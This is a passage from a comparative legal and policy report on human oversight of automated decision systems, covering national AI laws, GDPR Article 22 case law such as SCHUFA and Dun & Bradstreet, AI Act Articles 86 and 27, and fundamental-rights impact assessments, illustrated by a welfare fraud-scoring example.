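South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is much closer to the EU model. Its "high-impact" category covers areas such as health care, hiring, loans and eligibility for public services, so it could include a fraud score that decides who keeps a benefit. Under Article 34, the operator of a high-impact system must have people manage and supervise it. The operator must also plan for risks, protect users, keep documents and be able to explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible.

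The act binds organisations that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. Those who only receive such a product are treated as users and do not have the same duties. An employer that buys a screening tool might count as a user, and the duty to supervise would then stay with the vendor, even though the employer rejects the applicants.

The act's sanctions are mild, with no direct fine for poor supervision. The science ministry can investigate and order a correction, and an operator that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. By comparison, breaches of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Korean government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. It argues that the law should build trust and help a domestic industry grow, and that companies need time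 to learn the rules. The EU gave similar reasons for its own delay, but the Korean duties already apply.

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. The act sets out principles, including human autonomy, privacy, fairness and accountability. It requires the government to align other laws with the act and to develop a way of classifying risks. It mainly binds the state and has no penalties. A person who wants to challenge a particular decision will have to rely on another statute until ministries turn the principles into rules.

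Brazil's Senate passed bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version would ban some uses of AI, require human supervision of high-risk systems, and allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover for each violation. It would also give rights to people affected by AI systems, which makes it as much a rights law as a product law, whereas the EU's AI Act is mostly a product law. The bill's supporters start from the position of people subject to AI decisions, who usually cannot choose which system a bank or ministry applies to them.

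### Guidance in Japan and India

Japan has a general AI statute but leaves nearly all the substance to guidance. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires the government to adopt a national plan and issue guidelines in line with international norms. Companies must cooperate with official measures. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate, advise and publish information, but the act gives it no power to impose fines.

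Japan's government argues that the country has been slow to invest in AI and to use it, and that existing criminal, privacy and copyright law already covers much of the harm AI could cause. It also expects firms to follow official advice without the threat of legal penalties. That might work for a large manufacturer with a reputation to protect. A small lender with an unreliable scoring model has less to lose, and an applicant it rejected would have to find a breach of some other law.

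India reached a similar result without a new law. Its *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 list "people first" as one of seven principles and include human oversight under it. They recommend against a separate AI law for now, because existing laws can deal with many of the risks and early regulation could hold back innovation. The guidelines are voluntary, but a company that breaks the data protection or consumer laws they cite can still face penalties under those laws.

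### Existing regulators in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

The United Kingdom asks its existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. The government's 2023 white paper gave them five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. Human oversight is not a separate principle, but the medicines regulator can demand it for a diagnostic tool, and the data protection regulator can examine it when a company makes automated decisions about people. The penalty depends on which law the company has broken.

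Ministers defended this approach as proportionate, since the same technique may be harmless in a shop and dangerous in a hospital. In New Delhi, Kratsios similarly favoured sector-by-sector regulation for the United States, according to the trade site MeriTalk. Specialist regulators probably understand their sectors better than a general AI authority would, but two regulators may both overlook a system that falls between their remits. The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

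Canada relies on existing law partly because its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister's request to suspend Parliament ended the session. The Act would have placed duties on the operators of high-impact systems, backed by large fines. Federal departments must still follow a Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and developers of generative AI can sign a voluntary 2023 code that includes human oversight. Neither binds private employers, which are subject only to privacy, employment and human rights law.

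In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including human control or intervention to achieve meaningful oversight. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it dropped the proposal in favour of existing laws, voluntary guidance and an AI safety institute. The government argues that Australia already has extensive consumer, privacy and discrimination law, and should fill specific gaps instead of adding a second layer. However, for most software, no existing Australian law seems to oblige vendors to build an override button.

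### Why the instruments differ

Governments that choose guidance usually argue that AI changes too fast for legislation. This argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a duty to let someone stop a wrongful decision, because the need for that duty has changed little since the French law of 1978. The cost of compliance is a more serious objection. A small company may struggle to document and supervise its system, and a country that imports most of its AI may fear that foreign developers will withhold their products.

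A general statute covers uses that no regulator has thought about yet, but it needs an authority with enough staff. A binding duty can also be cheap to ignore if the fines are low, as they are in Korea. OMB's memo is only an administrative instruction, yet it has made some agencies withdraw systems, because a government can give its own departments orders that it could not give to companies without a law.

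Australia and Canada have given up or lost their general rules for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its own. Meanwhile, the US Congress is considering stricter rules for frontier models than any it has considered before. If both trends continue, a laboratory that develops a model could face closer supervision than an office that uses the model to decide who receives a benefit.

| Country | Instrument | Whom it binds | Human oversight and rights | On breach |
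|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, government | M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies | Human oversight of high-impact uses; review and appeal "when appropriate" | Agency must stop the use; no right to sue under the memo |
| United States, companies | Executive Order 14409 and White House accord (2026) | Nobody; developers take part voluntarily | Early government access to models; outside auditors | No penalty in the order |
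| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | Developers and organisations that offer AI products or services | Human supervision and explanations for high-impact AI | Corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won; grace period of at least a year |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act (2025) | Mainly the government | Principles, including human autonomy | No penalties |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 (Senate text, 2024) | Would bind developers and users of AI systems | Human supervision of high-risk AI; individual rights | Would allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover |
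| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | The government; companies must cooperate | Left to guidelines | Investigation and advice, no fines |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Nobody directly | Human oversight as part of "people first" | Only under other laws |
| United Kingdom | White paper (2023) and existing law | Regulators apply the principles in their fields | Contestability and redress; no separate oversight principle | Depends on the law broken |
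| Canada | Federal directive; voluntary code (2023) | Federal departments; companies that sign the code | Human involvement in some federal decisions; oversight in the code | Internal measures for departments; other laws for companies |
| Australia | National AI Plan (2025) and existing law | No new duties for companies | Human control in voluntary guidance | Only under other laws |

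## The right to human review and to an explanation

Duties on vendors and public agencies help a benefit claimant only if somebody enforces them. EU data protection law also gives her rights she can use herself. She can find out whether software decided her case, get an explanation, put her case to a person and go to court. The strongest of these rights depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. A city that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to claim that an official took part. The hardest cases are about how much the official has to do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

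### From the letter to the courtroom

Suppose the claimant gets a letter saying her payments will stop. If the decision was solely automated, the city must tell her so without being asked, and give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences. If the letter leaves this out, she can send an access request under Article 15. The city has a month to answer, or up to three months if the request is complex.

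She can also give her side of the story, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. If the city refuses or confirms the cut, she can complain to the data protection authority or sue, and she can claim compensation for any damage. She doesn't have to take these steps in order.

In practice she often can't wait for the explanation before objecting. In Germany, for example, people usually have one month to object to a benefit decision, so the explanation might arrive on the day the deadline expires. It is safer to object and ask for the explanation at the same time. Article 22 also doesn't oblige the city to keep paying during the review. National welfare law determines whether it must.

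### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a ban or only a right to object, which doesn't protect people who stay silent. A 2021 article by Luca Tosoni, cited in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), defends the second reading. The EU's Court of Justice chose the first in its *SCHUFA Holding* judgment (CJEU, 2023). Article 22 is therefore a prohibition in principle, and an organisation can break it even if nobody has complained, so it also protects people who don't know about the decision.

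An automated decision is still allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. The city would need such a law, because income support is not a contract and someone who depends on it can hardly consent freely.

Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent, which would leave out most decisions by public bodies. But the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the right to human intervention, to express their view and to challenge the result. The law must also require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. The conditions are stricter if the software uses health data, as a system for disability benefits probably would.

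### How much a person has to do

In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities set out a test for human involvement in decisions. The involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's results without any real influence on them, the organisation is still making solely automated decisions.

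For the official with the fraud scores, authority means that he can keep the payments going without his manager's permission. Competence means, among other things, that he knows what a score of 82 stands for. He also needs to see the bank statements and the claimant's letters, and to have time to read them. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so the city has to be able to prove all this, and a job description that mentions "final responsibility" would not be enough.

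In Baum and Laux's terms, an official is "in the loop" if payments can't stop until he clicks "confirm", but if he does so in every case, the decision can still legally count as solely automated.

Courts can disagree about whether the same human review was meaningful. Several drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for suspected fraud, and Uber replied that its risk team had looked at each case. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. Two years later, the court of appeal found that the team's role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its staff were qualified to judge.

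Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the word "solely". They expect that the vast majority of AI systems involve a person somewhere and so escape these GDPR protections, which gives organisations an incentive to mention a "human in the loop" without explaining further. They give no figures, and people can request their own data whether or not a human took part, but the incentive is real. If an official reads the file for two minutes, that may be enough to take away the claimant's right to a proper review by someone else, and regulators will rarely see how he reads it.

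### SCHUFA and the score that was the decision

The *SCHUFA* case shows how an organisation can lose this argument even when another organisation formally makes the decision. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ by the court, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

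The data protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA in 2020. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The judges found that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. As for its effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The score was therefore already a decision about OQ, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

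The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ would be unable to get an explanation from either of them, despite having a right to one.

The ruling gives no percentage for what counts as "strongly." As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, so the result might differ for a lender that behaves differently. The Council of Europe's phrase "substantially informed" is similarly vague.

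In the welfare example, the city normally runs the vendor's software and is responsible for both the score and the cut, whereas the ruling literally covers only scores that go to a third party. Still, if payments stop in 97 out of 100 cases above the threshold, the claimant's lawyer has a good argument that the score is the decision. It would be strange if the city could escape Article 22 just because the same organisation produces the score and acts on it. The city could answer that the official examined each file and usually agreed with the score, and the court would then have to look at the official's authority, time and evidence. The claimant's argument would be much weaker if a high score led only to a home visit.

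### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator turned down a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and in 2019 a federal court confirmed that the agency had not explained it properly. The agency had told CK little except that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

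CK had won, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered that the agency had done enough, so she went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court wanted the agency to hand over the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the intervals within which people receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could check all this.

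The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't refuse to explain because the system is too complex. Sending her the formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

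The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Spain's AI agency recommends the same type of explanation for the official who uses the system. For the claimant, it might read: "If your declared income had varied by less than €150 a month, your score would have been 71. Payments stop at 80." If her income varies because she does seasonal work, she can respond by sending payslips to prove it.

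An explanation like that cannot show whether the software flags people from her neighbourhood twice as often as others, because that pattern would only appear across many files. The city can also choose which change to report. It might mention the income and leave out that a different postcode would have had the same effect, although the ruling requires the city to tell her which data it used.

Vendors often object that the details are trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that the organisation must then give the information to the authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also found that an Austrian statute was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally ruled out access where that would compromise a business secret. A confidentiality clause between the city and its vendor presumably can't settle the question in advance either.

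### The German rulings of 2026

It is difficult to prove that a score caused a refusal without seeing the bank's files. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this easier on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. According to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts") (Hubrig, 2026), courts should presume that the score was the reason if the refusal came directly after SCHUFA sent it.

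The same rulings restrict the right to an explanation. The higher regional court in Dresden had required SCHUFA to disclose the weights of its criteria almost without exception. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the federal judges disagreed and sent the cases back for a new hearing. A person can demand details of the calculation only once the score has caused her a concrete disadvantage, such as a rejected loan or a lost flat.

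Hubrig argues that this turns a means of controlling one's own data into a way of limiting damage already done. The judges' position has a basis in *SCHUFA*, where the score became a decision only because lenders relied on it. If no lender has used the score, there may be no decision to explain. But Article 15 requires an explanation "at least" for solely automated decisions, so it could be read more broadly. The German approach would do little for a claimant who wants to check her fraud score before it costs her a month's rent, although the presumption could help her afterwards if courts extended it to public agencies.

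In another ruling, in March 2026, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that even a first request for access to personal data can be abusive, but the organisation has to prove it. The legal site Mondaq describes the case, in which an Austrian signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data thirteen days later. The ruling should not affect a claimant who wants to know why her income disappeared, though a city might claim that her request is abusive to gain time.

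### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output, including those where an official made the final choice, not only fully automated ones. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

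It would help a claimant when an official spent just enough time on her file to take the decision outside Article 22. But it entitles her only to an explanation, and she would have to use the ordinary appeals process to seek a new review.

She may not be able to rely on Article 86 yet. Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025), published before the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, gave the article's start date as 2 August 2026. That date may formally stand, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties. However, the article only covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a city could reasonably reply that its system does not count as high-risk, so it owes her no explanation under Article 86.

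Two courts have already asked the EU's judges about Article 86. In a dispute between the phone company Yettel and a customer, a Bulgarian court asks whether it can order a company to hand over source code, whether a consumer can demand human review, and whether the reviewer must be a judge. The second case concerns whether an expert satisfies Article 86 by checking the AI's result with his own professional skills and experience, according to EU Law Radar. If so, the right to an explanation could offer only reassurance, since the claimant would learn that somebody qualified agreed with the score but not why. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86.

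### Review rights in other democracies

Laws elsewhere differ most in whether they restrict automated decisions in advance or only let people react to them.

| Law | Decisions covered | Review | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Human intervention on request | Information about the decision |
| Quebec, Law 25 (rules in force since 2023) | Decisions based exclusively on automated processing | A chance to put one's case to an employee who can review the decision | On request: data used, reasons and main factors |
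| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act (rules in force since 2024) | Fully automated decisions | People can refuse decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties, with exceptions | On request |
| Brazil, General Data Protection Law (2018, amended 2019) | Solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests | Review, but not necessarily by a person | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets |
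| California, privacy regulations (2025) | Businesses' significant decisions by technology that replaces or substantially replaces people | Opt-out, or in some cases an appeal to a person instead | On request |
| Colorado, AI Act (2024, as first passed) | Important decisions in which AI is a substantial factor | Appeal with human review, if technically feasible | Main reasons for an adverse decision |

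The UK had the same rule as the EU until the 2025 act limited the restriction mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. An organisation can now automate most other decisions if it informs people, lets them respond and offers human intervention afterwards. The claimant's payments could therefore stop before any human review, which she would have to request. But the act counts human involvement only if it is "meaningful", so a British agency can't avoid even these safeguards by adding a token reviewer.

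Quebec also permits automated decisions, but its rules cover both companies and public bodies and apply whether or not the decision is significant. The employee must be in a position to review the decision, which excludes a call centre worker who can only read out the result.

In Korea, the right might not cover a benefit claimant, because the data protection act excludes fully automated decisions that agencies make under the general law on public administration. That law bars such decisions where officials have discretion.

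Brazil's 2018 law guaranteed review by a natural person. The government removed this guarantee by decree before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, arguing that human review would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. A company may therefore answer a complaint by running the data through software again. This can catch a mistyped income, but a bad model will produce the same error again. The AI bill that the Senate passed in 2024 would bring back human review for high-risk systems.

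California has one of the clearest tests of a person's involvement in a decision. A decision falls outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Earlier drafts also covered technology that only helped people decide, but the regulator dropped this after businesses objected. Companies have until January 2027 to comply. The rules don't bind public agencies, so a Californian claiming public benefits would have to rely on other laws.

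Colorado went further than California by covering AI that was only a substantial factor in a decision. In 2025, the legislature postponed these rights from February to June 2026, and the law was still being revised in 2026.

### Who uses these rights

One objection to review rights is that they shift the work onto the person least able to do it. The claimant has to recognise that software was involved, write to the right office, understand the reply and wait, while she has no income. CK won a final judgment in 2019 in her dispute over a €10 phone contract, and she was still trying to enforce it in 2025.

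The available figures support the objection. In 2022, four years after the GDPR began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found just over seventy court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on automated decisions under the GDPR in all of Europe. This total excludes requests that organisations settled without a dispute, which nobody seems to count. American health insurance offers a rough comparison, although people as well as software refuse claims there. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients with federal marketplace plans appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed about 44% of the refusals appealed.

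That second number also partly answers the objection, because review seems to be worth a lot to the few who use it. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 44% can't be applied to everyone else, but some of the unchallenged refusals were probably wrong too.

The rights can also protect people who never use them. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, the second-largest penalty under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. The case began with complaints that a human rights group submitted for 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed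 their accounts if the ratings stayed low. The company has since stopped the practice, which benefits every driver. Organisations also brought the case against SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

It was slow, however. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed. The fine does not give the drivers back their lost income. A group also needs to know that there is a problem, and 171 drivers who talk to each other can discover this more easily than benefit claimants who each received a letter at home.

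A city could take over much of the claimant's work without waiting for the law to change. It could print the explanation in the first letter and treat any reply before the payment date as an objection, continuing payments until an official has read the file. The claimant would then only have to answer a letter. The city would pay some benefits wrongly, but it could try to recover that money later, whereas an evicted tenant cannot easily get her flat back.

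## Assessing effects on rights before a system is used

The rights to an explanation and to human review help a claimant only after the city has decided her case. An impact assessment is meant to identify possible harms earlier. Before the city starts using its fraud score, it writes down whom the software could harm, how badly, and what the city will do about those harms. Article 16 of the Council of Europe's treaty calls on states to adopt measures of this kind, and the OMB memo requires American agencies to assess their high-impact systems.

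The EU and Canada have worked out the procedure in more detail. The EU assessment describes the human oversight that the AI Act already requires, whereas the Canadian assessment determines whether a person has to make the decision.

### Article 27 of the AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not include a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. Gill-Pedro, of Lund University's law faculty, describes the duty as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The omission dismayed civil society groups, and the European Parliament added the duty despite resistance from member states.

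The final duty covers fewer organisations than the rest of the high-risk rules. It applies to public bodies and to private ones that provide public services, for example in education, health care or housing, as the European Commission's *Recital 96* explains. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private company that uses AI to screen job applicants doesn't have to carry out an assessment under Article 27, although the Act lists hiring software as high-risk. Systems for critical infrastructure are also exempt.

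The city is a public body, so it must carry out an assessment before it first uses the fraud score. The amended article, reproduced in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists six elements the assessment must include.

| What the assessment must describe | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The software scores every open claim, and a score above 80 can stop payments |
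| How long and how often it will use the system | Monthly, for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | 1,000 households on income support, many with seasonal work |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful loss of income; more flags for some groups than for others |
| How it will carry out human oversight, following the vendor's instructions | Two trained officials, who may reject any score |
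| What it will do if the harm occurs, including complaints and internal responsibility | Restore payments within two days; a named manager answers for errors |

The list leaves out whether the city needs the software at all. Its last element covers what happens after someone has been hurt. In April 2025 the European network of national human rights institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to stress that the main purpose of the assessments is to prevent violations. It also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does.

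In similar cases, the city may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the vendor. This saves work, but the vendor won't know how many of this city's claimants pick fruit in summer. The city must update the information if it thinks something has changed.

The city then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. It does not need the authority's approval or have to wait for a reply. Data protection law is stricter. If an assessment under the GDPR shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

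Deployers will have to use an official template, which is not finished. The European Commission published a draft, prepared with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It also looked for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. The final version will become an online tool.

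The duty applies from 2 December 2027, but for systems already on the market by that date, public bodies have until August 2030. If the city starts scoring claimants in 2027, it might assess the risks only after nearly three years of decisions, which would defeat the purpose of an advance assessment. The civil society organisation ECNL objects in *AI Omnibus* that the EU made these changes without a proper impact assessment of its own.

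### Rating the harm to each right

Article 27 requires the city to name the risks but does not prescribe a way to judge how serious they are. The Italian law professor Mantelero (2026) provides one method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advisory note for researchers applying for EU funding. Mantelero designed the method to fit the AI Act, but the note is not official EU guidance.

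In the method described in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high and does not calculate a total score. Each rating takes into account the probability of harm, the number of people exposed to it, its severity and the difficulty of repairing it. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority released a free program in October 2026 that also uses four indicators for each right.

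Suppose the software flags 180 of the city's 1,000 households, and 160 of them have done nothing wrong. Payments stop after ten days unless an official objects. The officials clear 120 of the 160 in time, so 40 innocent households lose their income. The city might then fill in the ratings like this:

| Right | Likelihood | Reach | Severity | Difficulty of repair | Overall | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
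| Social assistance | High | Medium | Very high | High | Very high | Medium |
| Equal treatment | High | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Fair procedure | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Data protection | Medium | Very high | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgments, and another assessor could reasonably call 40 households out of 1,000 a low reach. But the city has to give reasons for each rating, which critics can challenge. Data protection has the widest reach, because the software processes everyone's data. Social assistance has the highest severity, because a family evicted in March can't easily undo the eviction with a back payment in May.

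The last column assumes that an official must approve each cut before it takes effect and that payments continue while a claimant objects. Both safeguards reduce the risk to her income and make the procedure fairer, but they do very little for equal treatment. If the software flags families of foreign origin twice as often without good reason, those families will still face twice as many investigations, however carefully the official reads each file. To prevent this, the city would have to change the model or stop using it.

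Combining the ratings into one score could hide the problem with discrimination, which the separate ratings show. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the four ratings after the safeguards average 2, or "medium", and the city might go ahead.

Article 35 of the GDPR already requires organisations to assess risky data processing. The assessment formally covers rights other than data protection, but Mantelero argues that these rights receive limited attention in practice and that the vocabulary of data protection obscures the reasoning about them. A city could write ten pages on encryption and retention periods without considering what happens to a household whose payments stop.

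The Digital Omnibus makes it easier for deployers to reuse a data protection assessment. Under the new Article 27(4), as the European Union adopted it, they may refer to the relevant parts or copy them into their fundamental rights assessment. This is sensible where the two overlap, because it avoids describing the same database twice. *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from the Catalan network of data protection officers DPD en xarxa, combines both assessments in a single form, which still runs to 64 pages. The risk is that deployers will copy in the data protection material and assess nothing else.

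### HUDERIA and the people affected

The city could complete all of this without speaking to any claimants. The recital on Article 27 only suggests that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society "where appropriate". HUDERIA, a non-binding method that the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted in November 2024, makes their involvement one of its four stages.

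The first stage is a context-based risk analysis. The city looks at where it will use the software, how the vendor built it and who will operate it, and then decides how thorough the rest of the assessment needs to be. It might stop here for a tool that sorts incoming forms. For the fraud score, it would go on to stakeholder engagement, identifying and consulting the people who could be affected. They might raise problems that an engineer is unlikely to find in the data. For example, seasonal workers might explain that their employers pay them weeks late, so an honest declaration looks like hidden income.

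In the third stage, the risk and impact assessment, the city judges how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it could be reversed, and how likely it is. These criteria are close to Mantelero's. The last stage is the mitigation plan, in which the city should first try to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, and only then plan to restore what people lost or compensate them. The city repeats the steps if the system or its use changes.

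The Council of Europe put the distribution of welfare benefits first among the examples in the treaty's Explanatory Report, and told states to consider imbalances of power when they assess risks. Such an imbalance also affects the consultation, since someone who depends on the welfare office may not want to criticise its software in front of her caseworker. A claimants' group or a legal advice centre could speak more freely.

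### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production, and to review the assessment on a schedule. These rules apply even if an official makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid them by having an official sign off on the system's output, as an organisation in the EU might try to do with Article 22 of the GDPR.

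The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questionnaire's 13 sections, which start with the project and the reasons for automating it and end with safeguards for data quality, fair procedure and privacy. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, each answer carries a weight, and the total puts the project on one of four levels. The level determines what the department has to do.

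| Level | Share of the maximum score | Who may decide | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | The system alone | Not required |
| II | 26% to 50% | The system alone | At least one expert |
| III | 51% to 75% | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert |
| IV | 76% or more | A person makes the final decision | Required |

Suppose a federal department ran the income support programme and its fraud software scored 58% on the assessment. That is level III, so an official would have to decide before payments stopped. But the assessment takes 15% off the score if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for its answers about safeguards, such as those for data quality and privacy. The score would then fall to about 49%, which is level II, and the software could stop payments without an official's decision.

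This design gives departments a reason to build in safeguards early and reserves officials' time for the decisions that matter most. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the measures that the directive requires at each level do not lower the level afterwards. However, a few answers can determine whether a system crosses a threshold, and the department that wants to launch the system gives those answers. Mantelero's method avoids this problem but has no fixed point at which a regulator can insist on a human decision.

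Canada's Employment Insurance programme uses a machine learning system to help sort its workload. The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the system's scores as 30 points for impact and 29 for safeguards. This put it on level I, the lowest level, which required no peer review and no notice to claimants.

The order in which files are sorted can affect how long someone waits for money, though the sorting may still be harmless. According to the assessment, officers go ahead with recalculating a claim if the claimant asks about her file, but without a notice she may not know she has a reason to ask. Because the assessment is public, it is easier for an outsider to raise this point.

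Many Canadian systems seem to have no published assessment. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, counted about 300 uses of AI in the federal government, while the official database held only 18 assessments. That gap is large for a rule that had applied for several years, but it overstates the number of violations, because the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions, and some of the uses were older or never went into service.

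The government has acknowledged some of the weaknesses. The official review *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) lists peer review, explanations and the timing of publication among the challenges. The secretariat's team calls the assessment a work in progress (World Privacy Forum, 2024) and has changed its questions and scoring over the years. A level II rating from one year may therefore not mean the same as one from another.

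### Who can read the assessment

Article 27 does not require deployers to publish the full assessment. Public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in the EU's database of high-risk systems, but the summary is not public if the system is for policing, migration or border control. Banks and insurers do not have to register as deployers, so a person refused a loan may find no public record of the assessment.

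Article 77 of the AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain any documentation created or kept under the Act if they need it for their work. A human rights institution qualifies only if it supervises or enforces the relevant EU law, which depends on the powers its country has given it.

In the Act's original version, an equality body that suspected the fraud score of discriminating could ask the city or the vendor for documents directly. Under the Digital Omnibus, it must go through the market surveillance authority, which must provide the documents without undue delay and, where necessary, get them from the city or the vendor first. That authority may have few staff and other priorities, and the requirement to act "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline.

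The change spares a small equality body from having to find out which company holds which file, and the body can ask for documents in accessible language and a machine-readable format. The two authorities must also help each other. The Omnibus does not affect other powers, so a data protection authority can still demand documents from the city under the GDPR. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the system has violated someone's rights, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

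Equality bodies also need to know what to look for. The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) presents a step-by-step method that a project with the Belgian, Finnish and Portuguese equality bodies produced in September 2026. The method helps equality bodies find out which system played a part in a case, gather the information they need, assess it legally and technically, and identify possible remedies. For the fraud score, the equality body would need to know how often the software flags each group and how often those flags are wrong, so an assessment that only notes "risk of bias: medium" would be of little use.

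### Do assessments change anything?

Critics fear, with some reason, that assessments under Article 27 will become mere paperwork. Deployers assess themselves, and nothing in the article prohibits them from going ahead despite a risk they have rated as very high. The penalties are also uncertain, because the Act's large fines apply to breaches of the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not to those under Article 27. Each member state has to set its own penalty for a missing or careless assessment.

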